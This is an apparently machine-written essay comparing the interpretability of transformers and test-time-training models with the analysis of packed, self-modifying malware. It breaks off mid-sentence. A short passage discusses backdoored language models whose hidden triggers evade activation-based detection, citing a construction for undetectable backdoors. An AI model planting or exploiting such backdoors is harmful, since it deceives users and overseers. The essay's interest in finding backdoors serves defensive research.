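# Interpreting neural computation that context sets up at run time, compared with the analysis of self-modifying code

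## The question, and the basic ideas from language models and malware analysis

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training fixes its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output, and in an ordinary language model they stay the same for every prompt. Given "hot → cold, day → night, big →", a competent model continues with "small". Given "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →", the same model continues with "grand", French for "big". The model did two different tasks with the same weights. What could someone examining the weights beforehand have found that showed which task the model would do?

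The weights don't contain the prompt a user will type, because the user chooses it. The same is true of any program that takes input. A calculator's code doesn't contain the sums its users will enter, but a programmer who has read the code still knows how every sum will come out. The question is whether a language model resembles the calculator. Perhaps the weights hold general procedures and the prompt only supplies the operands, in which case reading the weights is enough, at least in principle. Or the prompt may set up something closer to a new procedure, which doesn't exist until the model has processed the examples in the prompt. Someone who had read only the weights would then understand the machine that runs the procedure, but would not know what the procedure is.

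Malware analysts have a similar problem with packed programs. A packed program's working code is compressed or encrypted in the file, and a short routine restores it when the program runs, so reading the file reveals little. Analysts have developed techniques for recovering such code, and some of these might also work on neural networks.

The field that would use them is mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines it as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms", and likens this to recovering source code from a compiled program. This definition starts from the weights, but the two prompts give reason to doubt that the weights are the right place to start, or the only place one needs to look.

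### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Interpretability researchers mostly describe the next steps using the framework from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so Elhage and colleagues treat the stream's dimensions as a kind of memory. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software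 converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

The layers alternate between two types. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a set of units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. Only attention layers move information from one position to another. The opening prompts all end with the same two tokens, "big" and the arrow, so if their continuations differ, the difference reached the final arrow through attention.

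An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position $i$, with residual vector $x_i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into proportions that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

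These formulas leave out a scaling factor. The number $A_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream. The model's file contains every $W$ in these formulas but no $A$ or $x$, because both depend on the prompt. Elhage and colleagues separate the head into two halves: $W_O W_V$ determines what the head would carry over from a position if it attended there, while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ set the rule for matching positions, which determines where the head attends only once it is applied to a particular prompt.

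A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each new token its attention heads use the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recomputing these each time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. Since earlier positions never attend to later ones, a stored entry does not change as the text grows. When the model processes the last arrow in "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →", the earlier translations can affect the computation only through this cache. The cache and the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input) together make up the run-time state, so any task the prompt has set up must be somewhere in that state.

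Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Each worked example is called a demonstration, and a prompt with $n$ demonstrations is an $n$-shot prompt, so the opening prompts are two-shot.

Elhage and colleagues found a simple mechanism for one form of it in toy models that had attention layers but no MLP layers. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. A head in the second layer, the "induction head", uses its query to find a position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once, the head predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". These heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers, which makes sense because the second head depends on the first head's output. A March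 2022 follow-up in the group's publication series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in general. This literal copying cannot produce "small" in the opening example, because "big" has not occurred before and there is nothing to copy. Some further mechanism has to infer "antonym" or "French" from the examples and apply it to a new word.

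The pair of cooperating heads is an example of a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the aim of circuit analysis as finding the components that are "causally responsible" for a behaviour. A component may look relevant without affecting the behaviour, so researchers usually test a proposed circuit by intervening in the running model and measuring how its output changes.

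A feature is, roughly, a direction or unit in the activations that stands for one concept. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay from June 2022, Chris Olah writes that a good definition is surprisingly hard to find. Defining a feature as a property that people can articulate excludes concepts that people lack, while allowing any function of the input admits arbitrary mixtures such as a "car and cat detector". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but acknowledges that this is fuzzy. Interpretation would be easier if each feature matched a single neuron, but Olah reports that many neurons do not make sense individually.

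### Reading a program and running it

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, which are stored as bytes in the program file. A disassembler translates those bytes back into a readable list of instructions. It is the basic tool of static analysis, which examines a program without running it. In ordinary software, the code is easy to find. Roundy and Miller (2013), in *Binary-Code Obfuscations in Prevalent Packer Tools*, explain that compilers typically put all the code in one clearly labelled section of the file, where a tool can read it. A tool could also copy the code from memory at any point during the run, since this code does not change.

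Dynamic analysis observes the program while it runs. Itay Yona, an experienced reverse engineer, gave an example in a 2022 call with Nanda, who wrote down his advice in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose an analyst wants to find the part of Photoshop that checks serial numbers. The program is enormous, but a wrong serial number brings up an error window. The analyst sets a breakpoint, an instruction to halt, at every place in the code that opens a window, types in a wrong number, and sees where the program stops. The chain of function calls that led there points to the check, so the analyst doesn't have to understand the rest of Photoshop. The limitation is that a single run doesn't reveal code that runs only on other inputs.

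Nanda applies this distinction to neural networks, where static analysis means analysing the weights and dynamic analysis means running the model on various inputs. By that standard, most interpretability research is dynamic, however the field is defined. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) illustrates this by trying static analysis. It gives a language model the weights of another network as text and does not let it run that network. The paper describes this task as "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation" and contrasts it with circuit analysis and the other established methods, all of which need activations, access to internal states, or both.

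Even researchers who want to decompose a network's weights tend to run the network to do it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues for methods that decompose a network's parameters instead of its activations, partly because activation-based accounts make it hard to predict what a model will do on a different kind of data. But the paper describes these methods as explaining a network in terms of the parameters it uses "on each datapoint", and identifying those parameters requires data. A range of approaches lies between reading a file and watching a single run.

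### What a disassembler sees in a packed file

UPX, the "Ultimate Packer for eXecutables", is a free tool that makes programs smaller. According to its manual, many programs take up 30 to 50 percent less disk space after packing. Malware writers also like UPX and similar packers because packing defeats static analysis with little effort. Roundy and Miller cite estimates that at least 75 percent of malware uses some form of packing, and they regard most other packers as elaborations on UPX's basic scheme.

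UPX compresses the program's code and data and adds a small restoring routine, the stub, which takes up about 1,700 bytes in the Linux version. It changes the file's entry point, the place where execution starts, so that the stub runs first. On Windows it also replaces the import table, the list of functions that a program uses from system libraries. Analysts value this list because it reveals much about what the program can do. In the versions that Roundy and Miller describe, the new table lists only two functions, which the stub needs to look up all the others. When a user starts the program, the stub decompresses the code and data into memory at their original addresses, rebuilds the import table, and jumps to the original entry point, after which the program runs normally.

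In one packed practice sample listed on the security wiki aldeid, the section called UPX0 occupies zero bytes on disk but reserves 16,384 bytes in memory for the real code, which the stub has yet to unpack. The next section, UPX1, holds 1,536 bytes of mostly compressed material. A disassembler that sweeps through such data still outputs instructions, because many random byte sequences happen to decode as one. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025) call these "pseudo" instructions in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*. They also tried a method that decodes from every possible starting byte so as to miss nothing, but its false positive rate averaged 99.5 percent on programs packed with a tool called ZProtect.

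Mertens (2021), in *The UPX Packer Will Never Die!*, examines a real piece of malware before and after unpacking. The packed file had 53,027 bytes and imported eight functions. One section had an entropy of 7.90, a high value typical of compressed data, on a scale where 8 means that the bytes look completely random. Mertens then ran UPX's decompression command, which produced a 107,299-byte file containing Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords. The signs in the packed file had correctly indicated that it contained a hidden program, but none of them identified the program.

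Mertens could find this out without running the malware because the file contained everything needed to rebuild the code, and UPX's method is public. Attackers often alter the packer slightly so that the standard command fails. Analysts then usually let the stub unpack the code and copy the result out of memory. As Aslani writes in *Using reverse engineering techniques to see how a common malware packer works*, "If it runs, we can unpack it". Packing therefore makes code hard to read without removing any information from the file.

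The language model differs here because its weights do not contain the French examples. It is more like a program that downloads part of its code each time it starts. An analyst who has only that program's file is missing some of the code as well as the means of combining the pieces. Self-modifying programs overwrite their own code as they run, so there may be no single moment when all the code is in memory to copy.

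### Earlier comparisons

Olah's essay is the best-known attempt to take the analogy between networks and programs seriously. It matches a program's binary file with the network's parameters, the processor with the network architecture, memory with activations, and a variable with a neuron or feature direction. Olah argues that nobody can understand a network by surveying its responses to possible inputs, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Programmers can understand programs despite the same problem, because code is a finite description of behaviour on all inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but using it requires knowing what the activations mean, just as the statement `y = x + 5` is uninformative to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Olah therefore calls finding interpretable variables "arguably" the central task.

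This is a good argument for studying weights, but it treats anything a prompt sets up as data, because in Olah's scheme the parameters are the program and the activations are its memory. Programs and data usually stay separate like this, but in a packed program the stub writes data into memory and the processor then executes it. Olah's essay does not discuss that case, so it leaves open whether a language model's run-time state is ever more than data.

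Nanda's notes come from Yona, who reverse engineers software for a living. Nanda was most surprised by how little of a program reverse engineers try to understand, since they rarely aim to decompile it fully. Yona said that beginners get lost in registers and memory addresses, while experts guess what the programmer probably did, look for a shortcut, and examine the details only once they know which part matters. The notes also record a "big disanalogy", which is that software inputs have standard, well-known formats, whereas finding out how a network represents anything takes hard work.

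Yona had no general recipe for encrypted code beyond the principle that the computer has to be able to execute it, so "it must eventually be decrypted". For software, that is nearly a complete answer, because decryption produces ordinary machine code, which any disassembler can read. It helps much less with a transformer. The model has to use whatever the French examples left in its key-value cache, but the cache holds vectors, and there is no reference for what they mean. I think this disanalogy, which Nanda noted in passing, is the weakest point of the comparison.

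Florian Magin, who had worked on automated reverse engineering for three years, replied that the notes leave out the tools. Before a human looks at anything, programs such as IDA and Ghidra may spend hours building graphs of how control and data flow through the code and rewriting instructions into something closer to source code. Magin thought that modern reverse engineering is feasible only because of decades of work on such tools, and that interpretability will need the same to scale beyond toy models. Magin added that compilers usually keep a function in one place and call it from elsewhere, which gives the tools something to recognise, but that neural networks probably won't be organised so neatly. Yona agreed that graphs matter but doubted that they had taken decades. Neither of them discussed computation that doesn't exist until the model has processed a prompt.

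### Four views

Researchers who work on language models have taken up positions on that case, though often without stating them as such. Four are worth separating:

1. The weights, read once, are enough, because every computation that a prompt can bring about is one that the weights already determine.
2. Each run has to be recorded and traced, because what matters about a computation depends on values that exist only during that run.
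3. Context can be converted into an equivalent change to the weights, which an analyst can then read like any other weights.
4. The prompt is a program and the model is its interpreter, so that understanding the model without the prompt is like understanding a programming language without having seen the program.

Most of the researchers whose experiments bear on these four views do not argue from malware, and each view could be true without the comparison. The comparison is a hypothesis to test, one technique at a time. There is some reason to doubt it from the start, because a packer restores code that a programmer wrote beforehand, so an analyst who recovers that code can be sure there was a program to find. Nobody can be sure of that when a language model is given the prompt "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →".

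## In what sense a transformer rewrites itself as it reads

A transformer's weights do not change as it reads, but we can still test whether it rewrites itself against a precise definition of self-modification from malware analysis. Debray, Coogan and Townsend wanted to reason about packed programs, but formal accounts of what programs do nearly always assume that the code stays fixed. Their paper, *On the Semantics of Self-Unpacking Malware Code*, gives an account without that assumption. Applied to a transformer, this account gives two very different answers, depending on a decision the analyst must make.

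### Phases and snapshots

Debray and colleagues describe a toy machine whose memory is a row of numbered locations, each holding one number. The machine has five instructions: write a value to a location, read the next item of input into a location, jump, jump if a condition holds, and halt. The instructions are also numbers in memory, and a decoding function turns each number into the instruction it stands for. Nothing marks a location as code or data, so a program can add 7 to a number and then execute the result. Real processors work this way too, which makes packing possible.

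A trace records the machine's states during one run. The trace is code-modifying if the program writes to a location and later executes the instruction there. Writing among the program's instructions isn't enough by itself, because programs sometimes store data there and may only be updating that data. The location can be anywhere in memory, since malware can build code in areas that normally hold only data.

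The analyst next cuts the trace into phases. A phase is the longest possible stretch of the run in which the program executes no code it wrote during that stretch. To find the phases, the analyst replays the trace and keeps a list of the locations the program writes to. When the program is about to execute a location on the list, the analyst clears the list and starts a new phase.

This definition implies that every instruction a phase executes was already in place when the phase began. If an instruction had changed since then, the phase would have written to a location and then executed it, which the definition rules out. So a copy of memory from the start of a phase, called a snapshot, contains the program that the phase runs, and an analyst can read it like any ordinary program.

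Debray and colleagues use the example of Rustock, malware that combined a rootkit (software that conceals itself on a machine) with a spam-sending program. It arrives as a small unpacking routine and an encrypted payload. The routine unpacks a loader, and the loader unpacks the rootkit, so describing Rustock takes three snapshots. They represent such a history as a graph whose points are snapshots and whose arrows are labeled with the code that turned one snapshot into the next. An analyst of Rustock therefore has to read three programs and explain the two changes between them.

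They also want to build this graph without running the malware, by working out what the unpacking code would write. They acknowledge that this won't always succeed and that some locations will remain unknown. It cannot succeed when a program receives part of its code from outside, as a transformer receives its prompt. The toy machine's input instruction counts as a write, so a program that executes its input is code-modifying. If a transformer modifies its own code at all, it does so by executing its input.

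### A matrix that the prompt builds

A transformer writes to memory, since every attention layer adds a key and a value to the cache at every token. It is less clear whether it ever executes what it has written, because it has no instructions, only matrices that multiply vectors. The closest equivalent to executing a number is using it as part of a matrix that acts on a later vector, as the model does with its weights.

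By this standard, attention seems to execute the cache. The cached keys act as a matrix that multiplies the query, a softmax turns the result into proportions, and the cached values act as a second matrix that multiplies those proportions. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) restates an earlier finding that an MLP layer whose nonlinear function is a softmax computes $W_V\,\text{softmax}(W_K x)$. This is the attention formula with trained matrices in place of the cached keys and values.

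Without the softmax, the prompt's contribution is literally a matrix. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, give the derivation. Let the columns of $K_t$ and $V_t$ be the keys and values of the first $t$ tokens. Ordinary attention outputs $V_t\,\text{softmax}(K_t^\top q_t)$, leaving out the scaling factor and the final projection $W_O$. Once the softmax is gone, the brackets can move:

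$$y_t = V_t\,(K_t^\top q_t) = (V_t K_t^\top)\,q_t = W_t\,q_t, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top$$

This version is called linear attention. Each term $v_j k_j^\top$ is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector, which gives a matrix. The matrix $W_t$ turns queries into outputs as a trained weight matrix would, but it is built entirely from keys and values from the prompt. Each new token adds one term to it.

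Take two tokens with $k_1=(1,0)$, $v_1=(2,0)$, $k_2=(0,1)$ and $v_2=(0,3)$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

and the query $(1,1)$ returns $(2,3)$. Now let a different prompt swap the two values, so that the first key goes with $(0,3)$ and the second with $(2,0)$. The matrix becomes

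$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the query $(1,1)$ returns $(2,3)$ again. It looks as if nothing has changed. But this query matches both keys equally, so it returns the sum of the values however the prompt pairs them. The query $(1,0)$ reveals the difference: it returns $(2,0)$ before the swap and $(0,3)$ after it. The first matrix only stretches the two coordinates, while the second also exchanges them. An analyst who had tried only $(1,1)$ would have concluded that the two prompts set up the same function.

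The trained weights can be identical in both cases. Suppose each token's residual vector has four entries, and that $W_K$ copies the first two while $W_V$ copies the last two. The first prompt then consists of the vectors $(1,0,2,0)$ and $(0,1,0,3)$, and the second consists of $(1,0,0,3)$ and $(0,1,2,0)$. Reading $W_K$ and $W_V$ would show exactly how the layer builds its matrix, but not whether the matrix would exchange the coordinates, because that also depends on the prompt.

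With the softmax restored, the query $(1,0)$ gives the two tokens proportions of about 0.73 and 0.27. The output is $(1.46, 0.81)$ before the swap and $(0.54, 2.19)$ after it. The prompt still determines the function, but a single matrix no longer describes it, because the proportions depend nonlinearly on the query. According to Irie and Gershman, softmax adds the ability to pick one entry sharply out of a great many. Without it, a cache that grows forever can do no more than a matrix of fixed size, and the original linear transformers performed much worse than ordinary ones. The matrix $W_t$ therefore describes linear attention exactly, but is only a guide to what a standard transformer does.

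The construction is older than the transformer. Irie and Gershman trace it to the 1980s, when researchers criticised networks whose weights freeze after training and proposed adding a second set that changes quickly. None of those proposals let the network learn how the fast weights should change. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a design that did, in which a slow network learns by gradient descent to produce changes to the weights of a fast one. Each change was an outer product of two short vectors, which a network can output much more easily than a whole matrix. Long before anyone compared such a matrix with malware, Schmidhuber thought of a network's weights as its program, which makes the slow network a programmer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) later showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to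 this design, and described its outer products as "elementary programming instructions".

They also pointed out that the matrix has limited capacity. Two-dimensional keys leave room for only two associations that don't interfere. If the first prompt above continues with a third token that has the key $(1,0)$ and the value $(5,0)$, the sum for that key becomes $(7,0)$, which is neither the old value nor the new one. Later models such as DeltaNet avoid this with the delta rule, which subtracts what the matrix already returns for a key before adding the new value:

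$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

With $\eta_t = 1$, the new value literally overwrites the old one, so the key $(1,0)$ now returns $(5,0)$.

### Thirty-two thousand phases

If cache entries count as code, each attention layer writes code at each token and immediately runs it, because a token attends to itself as well as to earlier tokens. For Debray and colleagues, a new phase begins when a run executes something that the current phase wrote, so each layer starts a new phase at each token. A model with 32 layers that processes 1,000 tokens one after another would therefore go through about 32,000 phases.

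The theorem still holds for all of them, but it no longer helps much. A phase is now roughly one layer's work on one token, and each snapshot differs from the previous one by a single key and value per head. Rustock's snapshots are worth reading because each contains a program with its own job. In a prompt like "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →", the instruction to translate into French probably wouldn't be visible in any one of 32,000 nearly identical snapshots.

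The number of phases also depends on how engineers schedule the arithmetic. When software processes a prompt, it usually puts all the tokens through the first layer together, then through the second, and so on. Each layer then writes 1,000 entries before it uses any of them, and the run has about 32 phases, although the model, the prompt and the output are the same. Rustock's phases reflect a decision by its programmer, but a different schedule can reduce the number of a transformer's phases a thousandfold, so it is hard to see why they should be the natural units for understanding it.

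Another complication is what Debray and colleagues call "way-ahead-of-time" unpacking, where one phase writes code that the program executes only several phases later. They report that the tool Renovo could miss such code because it relied on each phase unpacking only what the next phase needs. Such delays are routine in a transformer. Token 900 can attend to an entry from token 3, so an analyst has to keep the whole history.

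Fortunately, that history is very regular. Malware can change its code through any mixture of additions, rotations and other operations on memory, and much of the analyst's effort goes into working out what a particular unpacker does. An attention layer always multiplies the residual vector by the same two matrices and appends the results. In a graph of snapshots, all the arrows for a given layer would therefore carry the same label, and an analyst would have to understand it only once.

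Ordinary attention also never alters an entry after writing it. The cache at the end of a run therefore contains all the earlier caches, and cutting it down to the first 500 tokens gives the cache as it was after token 500. Earlier states of malware that overwrites itself can't be recovered this way from its final state. They are also harder to recover in linear attention, which adds its entries into a single sum, and harder still with the delta rule. For a standard transformer, though, an analyst can replace the 32,000 snapshots with one rule per layer and one stored list. This regularity doesn't help explain what the vectors on the list mean.

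### Code or data

If cache entries count as data, the transformer never executes anything it has written, so it does not modify itself. The whole run is then one phase, the released weights are its only snapshot, and by the theorem they are the complete program.

We cannot use the definition to tell which reading is right, because a transformer has no program counter. In the toy machine, the program counter holds the location of the next instruction, and a location is code if the counter ever reaches it. The same difficulty can arise in software. An interpreter reads bytecode as data, so it never modifies its own code in this sense, although the bytecode determines what it does.

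Researchers who build models with fast weights have the same disagreement in different terms, although they agree on the arithmetic. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that trains a small set of weights on the text it is reading, but they call those weights "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". *ATLAS* (2025) objects to the word "training" for such updates and prefers "memorization", because typically no skill survives once the memory is cleared. In *Nested Learning*, by contrast, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) count the state that a network builds from its context among its parameters, under the heading "Models Have More Parameters Than We Knew". They accept that the network loses this knowledge when the context changes.

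An analyst who treats the cache as data can claim to be finished once they understand the weights, while one who treats it as code has a new program to read for every prompt.

It is more useful to ask how much of an explanation has to come from the cache. If a prompt contains a name for the model to repeat, the weights explain nearly everything and the cache supplies only the name. In the two-token example, most of the explanation comes from the cache. The weights explain how the layer pairs keys with values, but the difference between stretching and exchanging comes entirely from the prompt. Experiments are needed to find where real prompts fall between these cases, since the answer doesn't depend on what we call the cache.

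Even if we treat the cache as code, a transformer differs from malware in ways that mostly make the analyst's job easier. Nobody has hidden anything in the cache, since training favours whatever representation helps the model predict text. Some malware stays dormant if it detects a debugger, but copying a network's activations doesn't disturb the computation. Anyone who has the weights and can run the model can inspect every number at every step.

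The exception is that a transformer computes with continuous values. In a program, an instruction either executes or doesn't, so Debray and colleagues can discard junk that malware writes and never uses. Softmax gives every entry that a token can attend to an attention weight greater than zero. Strictly speaking, each token uses everything before it, so the analyst has to decide which contributions are small enough to ignore, even though many small ones can add up to a large one.

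### Models that change their weights while running

In an ordinary transformer, the most an analyst can do is re-express the effect of the context as a change to the weights, which a theorem makes possible. Some newer models really do make such a change as they read. Sun and colleagues' design replaces attention with a test-time training layer, which contains a small network $f$ with weights $W$. At each token, the layer takes one step of gradient descent:

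$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W\,\ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad \ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(k_t; W) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The loss $\ell$ measures $f$'s error in returning the value $v_t$ when given the key $k_t$, and the step of size $\eta$ reduces that error. The layer then outputs $f(q_t; W_t)$. Ordinary training fixes the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and can also fix the starting weights $W_0$, which all texts share. The later weights $W_1$, $W_2$ and so on are specific to each text.

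This is closely related to the matrix in the two-token example. If $f$ is a plain matrix multiplication, $W_0 = 0$, $\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and every gradient is computed at $W_0$, then each gradient is $-2\,v_t k_t^\top$. The steps add up to $\sum_j v_j k_j^\top$, which is exactly linear attention. Sun and colleagues also show that softmax attention fits the scheme as a learner that has no $W$ and instead stores its training examples and uses all of them for each query.

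They trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 2,000 tokens of context, the simpler version of their layer performed about as well as Mamba, a rival design that compresses the text read so far into a fixed-size state. With 8,000 tokens, it performed better than Mamba. In tests with up to 32,000 tokens, Mamba stopped benefiting from extra context after about 16,000, while the new layers, like a transformer, kept improving.

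The largest gain in their smallest model came from computing each gradient with weights updated at most 16 tokens earlier, instead of with $W_0$. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.70, out of a total drop from 15.23 to 11.09. Letting later updates depend on earlier ones therefore improves prediction, but it also makes the weights harder to analyze, because they are no longer a simple sum over the tokens.

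The *Titans* design of Behrouz and colleagues adds momentum, so a surprising passage keeps influencing later updates, and a forgetting term that can shrink or clear the memory. In the hardest of three tests of finding an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, the memory alone scored 80.6 percent, and the best combination of memory and attention scored 95.2 percent. Mamba2, DeltaNet and the earlier test-time training layer all scored zero. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that missing code and underspecified design choices made the original results hard to reproduce.

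In these designs the changing weights belong to a special module, so one could still argue that they are only memory. That argument is harder to make for the method in *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which overwrites part of an existing language model. The method changes the matrix in certain MLP layers that projects the neurons' output back into the residual stream. An analyst would treat this matrix as permanent in any other model. The method splits the text into chunks, processes each chunk with the current matrix, and then adds an update made of outer products. The keys in this update are neuron activations, and the values come from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones.

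The researchers prove, for a simplified case, that such an update raises the score of the correct continuation when a pair of tokens recurs and barely changes the other scores. The altered matrix can therefore complete a repeated "Mrs Dursley", as induction heads do through attention. Someone who examined only the attention heads, or only the released MLP matrix, would miss this second mechanism.

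Feng and colleagues tested the method on RULER, a benchmark for long texts, comparing the models with copies that had the same additional training but no updates while running. The method raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 74.3 to 78.7 percent at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 percent at 128,000, but lowered it from 96.6 to 96.1 percent at 4,000. Two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens. These gains are modest, but the method matters here because developers can add it to an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

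For such a model, a copy of the released weights is literally incomplete. Each chunk of a document updates the matrix in memory, so after the first chunk it no longer matches the one in the file. The software restores the original before the next document, and the file never contains the matrix that produced the answer. In the terms of Debray and colleagues, the file is the first of many snapshots, and the later ones depend on both the file and the text. To examine a later one, an analyst needs either a copy of the matrix saved at the right moment or the document, so that the model can be run on it again.

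Some later methods make this easier. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes the prompt into the fast weights before the model starts its answer. *MoNe* (2026) attaches a memory to a frozen model and updates the memory's weights one segment of text at a time. After the last segment, the weights stop changing and the model only reads from the memory, so a single snapshot covers them for the whole answer, much as it would for unpacked malware. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes selective updates that depend on the query, so a snapshot made for one question may not work for another.

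In most of these models, the rule for making updates stays fixed. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) separates the state that changes with each text from the slow parameters, which learn how to construct the updates before the run and do not change during it. An analyst may therefore still be able to learn the rule from the file of saved weights.

HOPE, the architecture that Behrouz and colleagues propose in *Nested Learning*, removes some of that stability because part of it learns its own update algorithm. *VisionHOPE* (2026) describes this part as five coupled memories, which store content, generate the keys and values, and control the learning rate and how much the model retains. What the model has stored and how it learns can therefore change together as it reads. When *VisionHOPE* applied the idea to images, unconstrained updates were unstable, so their step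 size had to be controlled. In the graph of snapshots, the labels on the arrows would change along with the snapshots. The released file contains only the starting values of both and the fixed procedure that updates them.

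## The view that the weights, read once, are enough

Unlike the models just described, an ordinary transformer uses the weights in its released file for every answer. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that the weights and the architecture together fully specify what a network does on every input. If an analyst could turn them into an account people can follow, it would cover even prompts nobody has typed yet. No set of runs can cover every prompt, for the reason Olah gave. Even a small language model with 67 million weights, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and room for 512 of them could receive about $10^{2407}$ different full-length prompts.

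This matters most when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, object that methods based on activations can find a backdoor only if the analyst already has the trigger. They cite a cryptographic construction for backdoors that no polynomial-time method (roughly, no practical one) can set off from outside. The weights still contain such a backdoor, but an analyst might not recognise it there.

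This view holds only if the weights contain rules that are short enough to read and that let an analyst work out in advance what the model will do with whatever the prompt supplies. It isn't enough that the weights determine every response. The source code of a Python interpreter also determines what every Python program will do, but an analyst can't learn what a particular program does by reading the interpreter alone.

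### Reading an induction head from its matrices

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time, follow such a rule. Elhage and colleagues could describe them in 2021 largely from the weights, because attention uses its matrices in pairs. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top \,(W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$$

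so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product, which Elhage and colleagues called the QK circuit. They called the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head carries over, the OV circuit. In a model without MLP layers, an analyst can multiply these products by the model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token. The result is a set of tables with one row and one column per token, and nobody has to run the model to read them.

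For an induction head, the calculation has to include the earlier head that records the previous token. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ the embedding of the token just before position $j$. The score is then

$$s(a,b) = e_a^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, (W_O W_V)_{\text{earlier}} \; e_b$$

and everything on the right-hand side is in the model's file. In an induction head, $s(a,b)$ is large when $a$ and $b$ are the same token and small otherwise. The OV table shows that attending to a token raises that same token's score in the output.

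Suppose that $s$ is 10 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, and take the nonsense prompt "dax wug blick dax". Only "wug" has "dax" just before it, so the softmax puts more than 99.9 percent of the last token's attention on "wug", and the head predicts "wug". If the prompt is "dax blick wug dax", the head predicts "blick". In "dax wug dax blick dax", the attention splits evenly between "wug" and "blick", so the head raises both words' scores equally. We can work out all three predictions from the two tables without running the head. The head resembles the calculator in that its tables contain the complete rule for finding the word that follows "dax" in a prompt, but not the word itself.

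This kind of reading still works on somewhat larger models with MLP layers. For *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three transformers that predict text one character at a time, then removed their embeddings so that the models could not run on text. Kundu gave the remaining weights, about 7.1 million, to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, which could compute with the matrices but not run any layer. Claude formed the QK and OV products without a hint. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the head that scored highest for induction when Kundu ran the complete models. It also named some weaker heads, and it never found one model's strongest previous-token head because it assumed that such heads occur only in the first layer.

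Claude answered "English" all 15 times when asked which language the training text was in, although two of the three models were trained on Python code and romanised Japanese. Without embeddings, the matrices showed how a head matches and copies tokens, but very little about what the tokens were.

### Dividing the weights into parts

Most of a language model's weights don't come in such convenient tables. An MLP matrix in the 67-million-weight model has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, and nothing in it marks where one operation ends and another begins. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces a method, adversarial parameter decomposition, for finding such divisions. It writes each matrix as a sum of outer products:

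$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each term is a subcomponent. Given an input $x$, subcomponent $c$ computes the number $V_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of $U_c$ to the output, so it reads along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$.

The difficulty is that every matrix has many such decompositions. Even the simplest one has several:

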